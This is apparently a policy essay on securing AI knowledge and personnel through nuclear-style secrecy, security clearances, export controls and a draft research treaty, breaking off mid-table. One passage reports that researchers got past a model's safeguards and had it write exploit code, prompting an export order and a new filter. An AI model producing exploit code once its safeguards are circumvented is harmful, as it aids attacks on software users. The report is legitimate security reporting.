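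The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created Restricted Data, a category of nuclear information that is secret by law from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 replaced that law but kept the category. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy.

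Restricted Data is called "born secret" or "born classified" because it is protected automatically, whereas other kinds of secret are protected only after an official decides they need it. Officials can only take information out of the category. According to Quist, the government doesn't have to own or control the information, so the law could apply to a physicist who worked out a bomb design at home. The Congressional Research Service (2003) lists the Atomic Energy Act, along with secrecy orders on patents, among the federal controls on privately produced science.

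A similar law for AI might help control a cheap training method, because the method would be secret before any official had heard of it. But its drafters would face a worse version of McMahon's problem, because the same technique can help a hospital read X-rays and help someone build general AI. The law would also apply to people who did not know they had discovered anything dangerous.

Courts have only once tested the government's power to stop private publication of born-secret information, and *Restricted Data*, an online encyclopaedia entry, calls the result inconclusive. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and in March federal judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

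While the magazine was appealing, a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that revealed much of the same information. The government dropped *United States v. The Progressive* in September, and Morland's article appeared in November. No higher court decided whether the born-secret rule can bind someone who has never had access to government secrets. In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations examined Restricted Data in a report that also covered cryptography, another field in which private researchers were producing work the government wanted to control.

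The case also showed that an injunction has practical limits, because if one outsider can work out a secret from public information, so can others whom the order does not cover. The harm was limited in 1979 because nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from a magazine article, but an article about an AI method could come with working code.

### How a researcher gets a Q clearance

A Q clearance, the Department of Energy's highest, gives its holder access to Restricted Data up to the Top Secret level. Researchers can't apply for one on their own. An employer has to sponsor them for a job that requires it, and even then they can see only the information the job calls for.

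The applicant first fills in a long form, Standard Form 86, about past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and arrests. Investigators check the answers against records, then interview the applicant and people who know them. This is a Tier 5 investigation, which the government also uses for Top Secret clearances.

Officials then judge the results under Security Executive Agent Directive 4, or SEAD-4, which has applied across the federal government since 2017. Its 13 guidelines cover subjects such as foreign influence, money, alcohol, criminal conduct and the handling of protected information. Each one describes what should worry an official and what might reduce the worry. For example, large debts count against an applicant, but they count less if they came from an illness and the applicant is paying them off. Officials are supposed to consider the whole person and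 to resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security. Applicants they refuse can ask for a hearing.

Until recently, investigators repeated the process every few years. Continuous vetting has largely replaced these repeat investigations. Computers search criminal, financial and other records for new information about clearance holders, and they alert security staff when they find something. The alerts then have to go to a human investigator. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) reports that the backlog of alerts needing further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter.

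The figures below come from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), the trade site ClearanceJobs, and a price list (2025) from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which carries out most federal background investigations. They cover Top Secret and other high-risk cases in general, not only Q clearances.

| Measure | Figure | Source |
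|---|---|---|
| Investigation, all cases, April–June 2026 | 82 days (goal: 45) | Performance Accountability Council |
| Whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January–March 2026 | 148 days (goal: 75) | Performance Accountability Council |
| Whole process, average of all Top Secret cases | 243 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Price of a Tier 5 investigation | $5,890 | DCSA |
| Extra charge for checks abroad | $990 | DCSA |
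| Price of continuous vetting | $83.40 a year | DCSA |

The 148-day figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases, which probably explains much of the difference from 243 days. Applicants spend 126 of the 243 days waiting for a decision after the investigation has ended. All these times are approximate because GAO, Congress's audit office, has found the government's data on clearance times too unreliable for proper oversight.

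Vetting people is cheap compared with training AI. At DCSA's prices, investigating 5,000 staff would cost about $29 million, less than a tenth of the price of the chips for a large training run. Continuous vetting would add about $417,000 a year.

The numbers are much less useful for judging the accuracy of vetting. US intelligence officials counted about 4.2 million people eligible for some kind of clearance in 2019, but the council's quarterly reports don't give the number of people with a Q clearance or the share of applicants refused. Even a refusal rate would not show how many of the refused applicants were dangerous.

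### Extra checks for people who handle weapons

People who work directly with nuclear weapons, or with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, must have a Q clearance and also join the Human Reliability Program, which screens them for signs that they have become unreliable or disloyal.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* requires members of the program to undergo a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review each year. They take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and some must also pass a counterintelligence evaluation that may include a polygraph. Anyone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years is ineligible. According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, members also take a written psychological test every third year.

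Members must report their own problems and any worrying behaviour by colleagues, and any doubt counts against the member. These rules may catch trouble that a search of public records would miss, but they also give people a reason to hide a drinking problem or depression.

The programme's most useful idea for AI companies is that before managers add a new kind of job to it, they must consider whether other controls, such as a physical barrier, could make the extra checks unnecessary. An AI company could similarly make it impossible for any employee to copy a model's parameters alone. It would then depend less on its ability to judge each employee's character.

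### Spies who passed and scientists who were shut out

Quist calls the Manhattan Project, the programme to build the atomic bomb, one of the best-kept secrets of the Second World War. Its security officers kept it from Germany and the American public, but at least two scientists at Los Alamos passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

Klaus Fuchs had been a member of the German Communist Party before he fled to Britain in 1933. British security officials knew of a report that he was a communist but gave it little weight because it came from the German authorities. When Fuchs went to America with the British mission in 1943, the Americans relied on Britain's assurances. He spied from 1941 until 1949 and confessed in January 1950, after American codebreakers had read Soviet messages that led investigators to him.

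Theodore Hall's case was different because an investigator would have found little. He came to Los Alamos from Harvard at 18 and offered secrets to Soviet agents in October 1944, several months after starting work. Even a perfect background check can't detect a plan that someone makes after being hired. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him, and the public learned about him only in the 1990s.

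Both men joined before Q clearances existed, so their cases are better evidence about wartime security than about the present system. But modern checks miss people too. In 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an airman with a Top Secret clearance who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. An Air Force investigation found that people in his unit had seen him looking at material he didn't need and had not reported all they knew, despite their duty to do so.

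Other scientists lost their clearances although nobody showed that they had betrayed anything. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, had relatives and friends in the Communist Party. The army cleared him anyway in 1943, and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over nuclear weapons work, confirmed his clearance in 1947. The commission suspended it in December 1953. A review board found that he was loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and in June 1954 the commission voted four to one to revoke it permanently.

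Officials already knew about most of Oppenheimer's communist ties when they cleared him in 1947. By 1954 the politics had changed, and he had made enemies by opposing a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. In 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, cancelled the 1954 decision against him because the process had been unfair. Officials can reach opposite conclusions from much the same file, so a clearance depends partly on who is judging and when.

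Qian Xuesen, the rocket expert whom the United States deported in 1955, had also lost a clearance. Rehman recounts that Qian had served on an American government advisory board and gone to Germany to question the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. After Qian lost his clearance in 1950, American officials kept him from leaving for five years, partly because they hoped the secrets he knew would go out of date.

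The delay achieved little. Qian's ability to train engineers and run a missile programme went out of date more slowly than the details of an American rocket, and he left vowing never to return.

Rehman calls the deportation a textbook example of harmful exclusion. But he also says no Chinese-born or Russian-born AI scientist should remain in the United States without "a draconian naturalization and security clearance process", though he warns against racial profiling. A process that harsh could drive away some of the Chinese graduates who make up about a third of the leading researchers at American institutions.

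### Why most alarms would be false

Spies are rare, so most of the people flagged by even an accurate check will be loyal. Suppose the leading AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, of whom 10 would leak secrets if they could. Suppose also that a check catches 90% of would-be leakers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 9 would-be leakers and about 250 other people, so only about 3.5% of those flagged will be would-be leakers.

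This is the base-rate problem. If *p* is the share of staff who would leak, *s* the share of leakers the check catches and *f* the share of loyal staff it wrongly flags, then the chance a flagged person is a leaker is *ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct ones unless *f* is tiny too. For half the flagged people to be leakers in this example, the check could wrongly flag only about 0.18% of loyal staff, or one in 550.

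A second check with the same accuracy can help, but the company has to choose between flagging anyone who fails either check and flagging only those who fail both.

| Whom the company flags | Leakers flagged | Loyal staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a leaker | Chance of flagging all ten leakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who fails a single check | 9 | 250 | 3.5% | 35% |
| Anyone who fails both of two checks | 8.1 | 12 | 39% | 12% |
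| Anyone who fails either of two checks | 9.9 | 487 | 2% | 90% |

The second rule suits a company that wants to be fair to its staff. The third suits a government that believes a single leak could be disastrous, but it puts almost a tenth of the workforce under suspicion. These figures are correct only if the two checks' errors are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Someone like Hall, with nothing in his past to find, would probably pass both checks.

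The harm from false alarms depends on what the company does next. If it has a short conversation with each of the 250 people, the harm is modest. If it treats every doubt as a reason to remove someone, as the Human Reliability Program does, it could lose 250 loyal researchers to stop 9 leakers. Some of the 250 might take their skills to a rival or another country.

A check that treats relatives in China as a warning sign will also flag loyal Chinese-born researchers far more often than other loyal researchers. It might still be worth using if leakers were much more common in that group, but a company would need more evidence of that than a handful of famous spy cases.

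### Vetting inside AI companies

The US government has begun to offer AI companies help with such checks. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days to protect the most advanced American AI from theft and distillation. The government may offer several kinds of help, including "assisting with personnel vetting".

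The offer is voluntary. It doesn't require researchers to get clearances or companies to check their staff, and it doesn't limit what they may build. It is therefore a way to deny technology to a rival rather than to restrain AI. The memorandum also calls for a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems. This would give officials a list of some experts, but only for requesting their help.

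The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies, has drafted a more detailed plan. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company could protect its models against the most capable governments. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Every job would be assigned one of five sensitivity levels, based on what the person doing it can access.

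| Level | What the employee must accept |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A standard confidentiality agreement and some monitoring |
| 3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also giving notice of travel, and needing a second person's approval for critical actions |
| 5 | Also special rules for guarding model parameters, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone would fill in a private version of Standard Form 86. At levels 4 and 5, investigators would also interview employees and people who know them. The company would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only level 5 staff could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be there together.

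Just Security recommends including a similar approach in a company's technology control plan, its written rules on access to controlled technology. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and government blacklists. Employees who test whether unreleased models can help with weapons or hacking would answer questions about their foreign ties. The few who could copy a model's parameters or switch off its safeguards would undergo something close to a SEAD-4 review.

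Grading the checks makes the base-rate problem more manageable. If only 100 of the 5,000 staff can copy a model, and they are no more likely to leak than the rest, a check that wrongly flags 5% will produce about five false alarms. A company can investigate five cases properly. Requiring two people for every critical action also gives some protection against a leaker the check missed.

Clearance levels work better for protecting finished models than research methods. A company can keep a model's parameters in a few guarded places, but RAND points out that knowledge of how to build models is much harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. To protect its methods, a company would have to put most of its researchers in the upper levels, which would again increase the number of false alarms. If training becomes cheap, the methods will need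 the most protection.

### Limits on what private employers can find out

A company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, because it has no access to intelligence files and may use only sources legally open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private checks are good enough against the attackers they have in mind, and think companies may need help from the state. They also list screening foreign citizens as an unsolved problem. Clearances don't readily solve this, since the US government normally grants them only to American citizens.

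State law adds another obstacle. Most of the leading American AI companies are in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to look into someone's character and way of life. The employer must tell the person in writing what the investigation will cover, get written permission and offer a copy of the report.

A spy who saw a copy of the report could learn what the investigators know. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the law can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. Just Security suggests the government could keep the sensitive findings and give the company only a recommendation on access. It also suggests Congress could override the procedural parts of such laws for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

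Either change would make it harder to correct mistakes. In the example above, more than 96% of the people flagged by a single check are loyal, and many of the alarms would come from errors such as confusing two people with the same name. The person under suspicion is often best placed to spot such an error. An independent official who could see the whole file and hear the employee's side would protect people better than a secret recommendation, and a possible spy still wouldn't see the file.

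### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Security clearances work because the government controls something that applicants want. In nuclear weapons work, that includes the secrets, the laboratories and the plutonium. A physicist who refuses a background investigation can't get access to any of them. AI researchers who refuse to be vetted can still read thousands of published papers, download an open-weight model and rent or buy chips.

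Fission research began in universities, but the government took over before anyone knew how to build a bomb. By the time most people had heard of the atomic bomb, the government owned the important facilities and paid nearly everyone who worked on the bomb, including the staff of private contractors, so it was in effect the only employer. Frontier AI has several large employers and many smaller ones, and most of their basic methods were public before any government thought of restricting them. A secrecy law passed today could cover new discoveries, but it could not restore secrecy to methods that are already public.

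Nuclear weapons technology also changes slowly enough for a long investigation to make sense. If the efficiency of AI training improves threefold a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves in less than eight months, which is about the average wait for a Top Secret clearance. New staff could start on less sensitive work while they wait, as most federal employees do, but that would be difficult for a researcher whose main value is knowing how to train the company's best model.

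Vetting could still protect things that a small group can't easily get elsewhere, such as a company's unpublished methods or an unreleased model able to do AI research. Thiergart and colleagues have this in mind when they name a company close to fully automated AI research as a main user of their standard. Preventing the theft of such a model could delay a small group that needed it. Vetting would not affect a group that had found a cheap training method itself, because nobody in that group would have any reason to apply for a clearance.

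## Export rules that apply to knowledge and to people

The United States already restricts what some researchers at private companies may tell their colleagues. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover products and knowledge with both civilian and military uses, explaining a technology to a foreign colleague can count as exporting it, even if both work in the same U.S. office. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations.

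### When a conversation counts as an export

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.13 Export* defines exporting to include shipping something abroad and releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. BIS calls the second a deemed export. Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use something, and source code is a program as people write it. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, the version a computer runs.

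According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, people release technology when they let a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or when they share it with one in speech or writing. A researcher could do this by explaining a method over lunch or leaving it on a whiteboard. Giving someone the password to a folder of controlled files requires the same permission as sending the files.

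The definition of release used to be wider. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), it also included using "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" in another country. An engineer who moves abroad still may not teach controlled technology to others without permission, but the definition no longer mentions simply using American experience, which includes tacit skill, in a new job.

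A deemed export counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a researcher leaves China and becomes a Canadian citizen, telling that researcher about a technology counts as sending it to Canada. The rule doesn't apply to anyone with a US green card or to certain protected groups such as refugees.

The company needs a licence only if it would need one to send the same technology to that country. This depends mainly on whether the technology is on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items. Anything else that falls under the regulations is labelled EAR99 and can go to most countries without a licence.

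Under the bureau's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), each application an employer submits covers one person and includes that person's passport, visa, publications, military service and full work history, with an explanation for any gap. The employer must also describe exactly what the person will do with the technology and how the employer will keep it from other foreign staff.

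BIS's policy is to approve the application if the employer accepts its conditions and BIS sees no unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users or uses. The employee must promise in writing not to pass the technology on. Once a year, the employer reports any change in the employee's job or immigration status. If the employee has left, the employer should also report why and where they went, if it knows.

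BIS therefore keeps fairly detailed records on a small number of foreign experts, but it stops asking for reports once they get green cards. Rehman's proposal to give green cards to foreign doctoral graduates would help keep them in the country, but it would also exempt them from the deemed-export rule.

### Stricter rules for weapons

The State Department runs a separate system, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), for weapons and the technical data behind them. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, ITAR takes into account every citizenship a person has ever held, so changing passports makes much less difference than under the other system.

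| Situation | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Countries a release counts towards | The latest citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship ever held, and any current permanent residency |
| Colleague who was a Chinese citizen and is now Canadian | Canada | China and Canada |
| Chinese citizen on a US work visa | Needs a licence if the technology needs one for China | Needs a licence, which the State Department's policy is to refuse |

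One ITAR exemption depends on employees' behaviour as well as their nationality. According to Just Security, it allows some transfers if the organisation receiving the data checks its employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, including regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, and business ties. The State Department wrote this test for foreign companies that receive American arms data and employ people from third countries. An American AI company could copy the test, but it couldn't use the exemption for its own staff in the United States.

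ITAR is awkward for AI companies because a model can produce weapons information that nobody stored in a file. Staff who test whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon may not know whether an answer counts as arms data until they read it. Just Security suggests excluding Chinese citizens from that kind of testing rather than from the model altogether.

### Why most AI knowledge gets through

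The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists two exclusions that are important for AI. The regulations do not cover published technology or the results of fundamental research. Research is fundamental if its results are of a kind ordinarily shared widely and the researchers have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons.

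Suppose a researcher at an American company discovers how to train a model with a tenth of the usual compute, and a Chinese colleague on a work visa asks how the method works. Because the company has decided to keep the method secret, it doesn't qualify as fundamental research, and export regulations apply. But most AI training methods aren't on the Commerce Control List, so the researcher can usually answer without a licence.

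If officials had added the method to the list, the researcher would need a licence before answering. The researcher could still explain it without one to any American, or to a Chinese colleague with a green card. If the company later posted the method online, it would count as published and the regulations would no longer apply to it, so anyone could read it, including people in Beijing.

Authors can share a paper abroad before it is published. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) includes an official answer to a scientist who wanted to send a foreign journal results from a field that required a licence for every country except Canada. No licence was necessary, because the regulations did not cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. The answer would have been different if an employer or sponsor had restricted publication.

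These exclusions protect ordinary science, but they make export law a poor tool for containing a cheap training method. The law can stop a company from sharing the method with a foreign employee but lets the company publish it. It also doesn't stop Americans from using the method to build a dangerous system.

Officials have already made exceptions to the exclusion for published material. Some encryption software stays under the regulations after publication, although a printed book containing the same source code does not. Computer files ready for a machine to use in making a gun also stay under the regulations when someone posts them online. BIS could try to write a similar exception for code that trains dangerous AI.

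Such an exception would probably face a First Amendment challenge. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code sued over the licensing rules. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rules violated free speech, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case. The government then relaxed the rules, and the court never settled the question.

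### Americans who work for Chinese companies

Deemed exports concern foreigners in the United States, while section 744.6 of the same regulations concerns "US persons", including American citizens and green-card holders, anywhere in the world. It can require a licence for what they do, even if they use no American technology. For many years it mainly covered help with missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and BIS later added work for certain military intelligence services.

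On 7 October 2022, BIS extended the rule to advanced chips. Americans now needed a licence to ship, service or support the use of equipment for making such chips at factories in China. The rule covered processors made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology or better, and advanced memory.

Companies responded within days. According to press reports, the American equipment makers Lam Research and KLA withdrew staff from the Chinese memory-chip company YMTC. The Dutch company ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, and the Chinese equipment maker Naura told its American engineers to stop development work. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies.

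Some of those people had to choose between their jobs and their citizenship. Gerald Yin, an American citizen, had founded the Chinese equipment maker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley. By 2025 he was a Chinese citizen again, according to the company's annual report. A rule based on citizenship had less effect on people willing to change theirs. BIS narrowed the rule in October 2023 by exempting many Americans who worked for companies based in the United States or allied countries.

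These cases show that a government can quickly pull many of its citizens out of a foreign industry. It is unclear how much this slowed the industry, because BIS also restricted exports of the equipment itself on the same day. Chip factories were also unusually easy to target, since they are few and large and depend on regular visits from foreign technicians.

Rehman's proposed ban on US citizens working for Chinese AI companies would go much further, because it would cover any work for those companies rather than a particular activity. He compares AI engineers who work for ByteDance, Alibaba or Meituan to former Western fighter pilots who have trained the Chinese air force. He argues that restricting chips makes little sense if Chinese companies can hire engineers from OpenAI, Meta and Google in Silicon Valley. He imagines a future executive order imposing the ban, and thinks countries such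 as South Korea may need a similar ban.

The ban would close a gap. In May 2025, BIS warned that Americans who help train AI models for Chinese organisations may need a licence if they know the models are for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial work is still allowed, although a method developed for a chatbot could later help an army.

But Rehman's ban would cover only citizens. A Chinese engineer at an American company could still move to Alibaba, and would be more likely than an American colleague to want to. The ban would also be weak as a way to restrain AI everywhere, because American engineers who left ByteDance's California offices would probably take jobs at OpenAI or Google.

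### The order against Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 the government suddenly applied export rules to the products and staff of Anthropic, an AI company that had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to a few partners working on computer security.

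Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit one. The government learned of their report. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could use either model. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent the letter.

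Anthropic said that day in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order included foreigners on its own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

In the letter, the department relied on two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require licences when technology might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains why this use of the powers surprised lawyers. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had also said that using software over the internet, without receiving its code, was not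 an export. And it had never used the military-intelligence provision to restrict foreigners from every country.

Anthropic argued that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, blocking foreigners from Fable kept little from them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Cyber Security News reported that more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government still had a reason to worry about Mythos, which Anthropic itself calls better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

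An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

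By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. None of these concessions concerned the nationality or background of its employees.

For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign researchers could not use a model that some of them had presumably helped build, though nobody had accused them of anything. Just Security warns that the government could restrict any company's next model in the same way. It also cites a report by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from frontier models but dropped the idea after companies objected.

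### Technology control plans

Just Security recommends that AI companies prepare for such orders with technology control plans, the written access rules that defense contractors and chip companies have used for decades. BIS looks for six elements in these plans: commitment from management, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and regular self-checks.

An AI company would need to adapt the plan because its models can generate controlled information on request. A conventional company records who opened which file. Just Security advises AI companies to also record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, which could help them find violations and report them to the government. Only a few roles would need a licence.

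With a plan, most foreign employees could keep working. A company that had already identified and checked the employees who could access a restricted model would have a better case for a quick exemption. But a plan would not have kept Fable 5 online for the public in June, because Anthropic's difficulty was identifying its customers.

Companies also have to police themselves. *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*, from the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, summarises an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general. The auditors found that BIS had no programme for testing whether companies' internal controls worked, and no other assurance that the controls were in place. BIS apparently thought the companies' own controls and its outreach to them were enough.

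### What licence figures and audits reveal

The same audit described an exemption that BIS introduced with the October 2022 chip restrictions. It let American companies share the newly controlled chip technology with Chinese citizens in the United States without deemed-export licences. BIS and other agencies feared that requiring these licences would harm American innovation, and they expected companies to guard their own secrets. An American engineer could still need a licence to help a chip factory in Wuhan.

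The auditors also reviewed 76 of the 17,801 licences for exports to China that BIS approved between October 2017 and September 2022. They found none that broke the rules. That is reassuring, but the sample is small. If the auditors chose it at random, as many as 4% of all the licences, or about 690, could have been improper and the sample could still plausibly have contained none of them. The review also did not cover companies that should have applied for a licence but did not.

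The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 applications of all kinds in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS processed nearly 38,000 in fiscal year 2023 and approved 85% of them. These totals don't separate deemed exports from shipments of goods, so they don't show how many foreign researchers hold licences.

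The average processing time for an application grew from 38 days in fiscal year 2023 to 62 days in 2025. BIS points out that this is still well under the legal benchmark of 90 days. According to a much more critical letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department has lost about 20% of its staff, and some routine applications have waited indefinitely.

A delay is more disruptive when the application concerns a person, because the company has to keep the employee away from the controlled work until BIS decides. If the government put frontier training methods on the control list, and 1,000 of the roughly 5,000 technical staff whom Scher and colleagues counted at the top companies needed licences, the bureau's yearly workload would grow by only about 3%. But at 62 days each, the applicants would wait a combined total of about 170 years. Many could do other work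 in the meantime, but probably not the work they were hired to do.

### The security case and the cost in lost talent

There are good reasons to worry about staff passing secrets to China. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about its AI computing systems to a personal account while he was secretly involved with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him in January 2026 of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. A court also sentenced Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft-engine technology, partly by inviting a GE Aviation engineer to China.

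Laws against theft already covered both men. Deemed-export rules can add protection before a theft, but only if the technology is on the control list. Ding took files that his job allowed him to open, so checking records for unusual copying might have caught him sooner than checking his citizenship.

The best evidence on the harm done by pursuing such cases too broadly comes from the China Initiative, which the Justice Department ran from November 2018 to February 2022 to combat economic espionage and trade-secret theft. Many of its cases instead concerned professors who had allegedly failed to disclose links with China. In 2021, MIT Technology Review built a database of 77 cases from official announcements and court records. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the main law against economic espionage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then, and nearly 90% of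 all defendants were of Chinese heritage.

Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in late 2021 and early 2022 for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% of those with federal grants wanted to avoid applying for more. But 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

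Xie and colleagues also used the addresses on published papers to trace scientists of Chinese descent who left American institutions. The number leaving rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share who went to China grew from 48% to 67%. The increase was steeper after 2018, but the pandemic, visa restrictions and better-paid jobs in China could explain part of that. The number of Chinese scientists in the United States also grew over the period, so more departures don't necessarily mean each scientist was more likely to leave.

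Researchers who think about leaving also don't necessarily leave. Sheehan and Zhuang traced Chinese-origin AI researchers who had lived through the China Initiative and found that most were still at American institutions in 2025. AI researchers at American companies earn a lot and depend less on federal grants than professors do, which may be why so many stayed.

The programme and the wider tension between the two countries may have had more effect on people who had not yet arrived. *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), by Robert Flynn and colleagues, used CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after relations worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who attended became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking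 countries instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2–6%.

The study's comparison group makes it better evidence of cause than a count of departures, but it measures the effect of the whole political climate. The China Initiative began only near the end of the period, and deemed-export licensing was just one of many things a student might have worried about. A rule requiring checks for the few people able to copy a model's parameters would probably deter far fewer students than one barring all Chinese citizens from frontier work. Under the broader rule, American companies would notice the employees who resigned but would have no record of the students who chose Toronto or London instead.

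## Registering researchers and checking what they work on

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban some research, whatever the researchers' nationality, while export rules limit who researchers can share a technology with. The treaty's Articles VIII to X are the fullest proposal yet for overseeing AI researchers.

### What the draft would ban

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

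- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of training AI on scattered computers outside monitored sites, or of evading the limits on compute
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a single application, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, stays legal as long as it doesn't also advance general abilities.

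An international office called the Research Controls division would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to stop banned research and could not support it by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The wording is broad so that nobody can avoid the ban by spreading the work over several countries, for example by having a company in one country hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

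### How officials would check

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, tells them what is restricted and punishes those who break the rules. It would also run a secure channel for people to report dangerous discoveries they make by accident. Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe, and suggest that governments could consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

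The article also lists checks that foreign officials could carry out. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who used to do restricted work or who now work close to it, and the researcher's own government could supervise the interview. Officials could also monitor where these researchers are employed and place auditors inside organisations that might be hiding banned work, such as former AI laboratories.

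The paper's precedent for monitoring employment is the International Science and Technology Center, which paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian work. An online version of Article IX also includes researchers' whereabouts. An agency can track people's jobs by asking employers occasionally, but tracking their whereabouts would require knowing about their travel too, which is closer to how police supervise someone on parole.

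Article X protects people who report violations, including employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, along with their families. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would keep them quiet, and it requires governments to offer them asylum and travel documents. A similar American law from 1949 let up to 100 defectors a year settle in the United States with their families.

Countries could also request an inspection of a suspected site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. But according to MIRI's *Summary*, the treaty's Executive Council would first have to approve the inspection unanimously. The Council's initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government has no right to refuse such an inspection, though Scher notes that no country has yet requested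 one. The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country, which might be enough for large data centres but not for small laboratories.

### Registration, licensing and monitoring

Registration means researchers must be on an official list and report their employer and field of work. Licensing means they need permission before starting certain work, and monitoring means someone checks what they actually do.

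| Rule | Existing example | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
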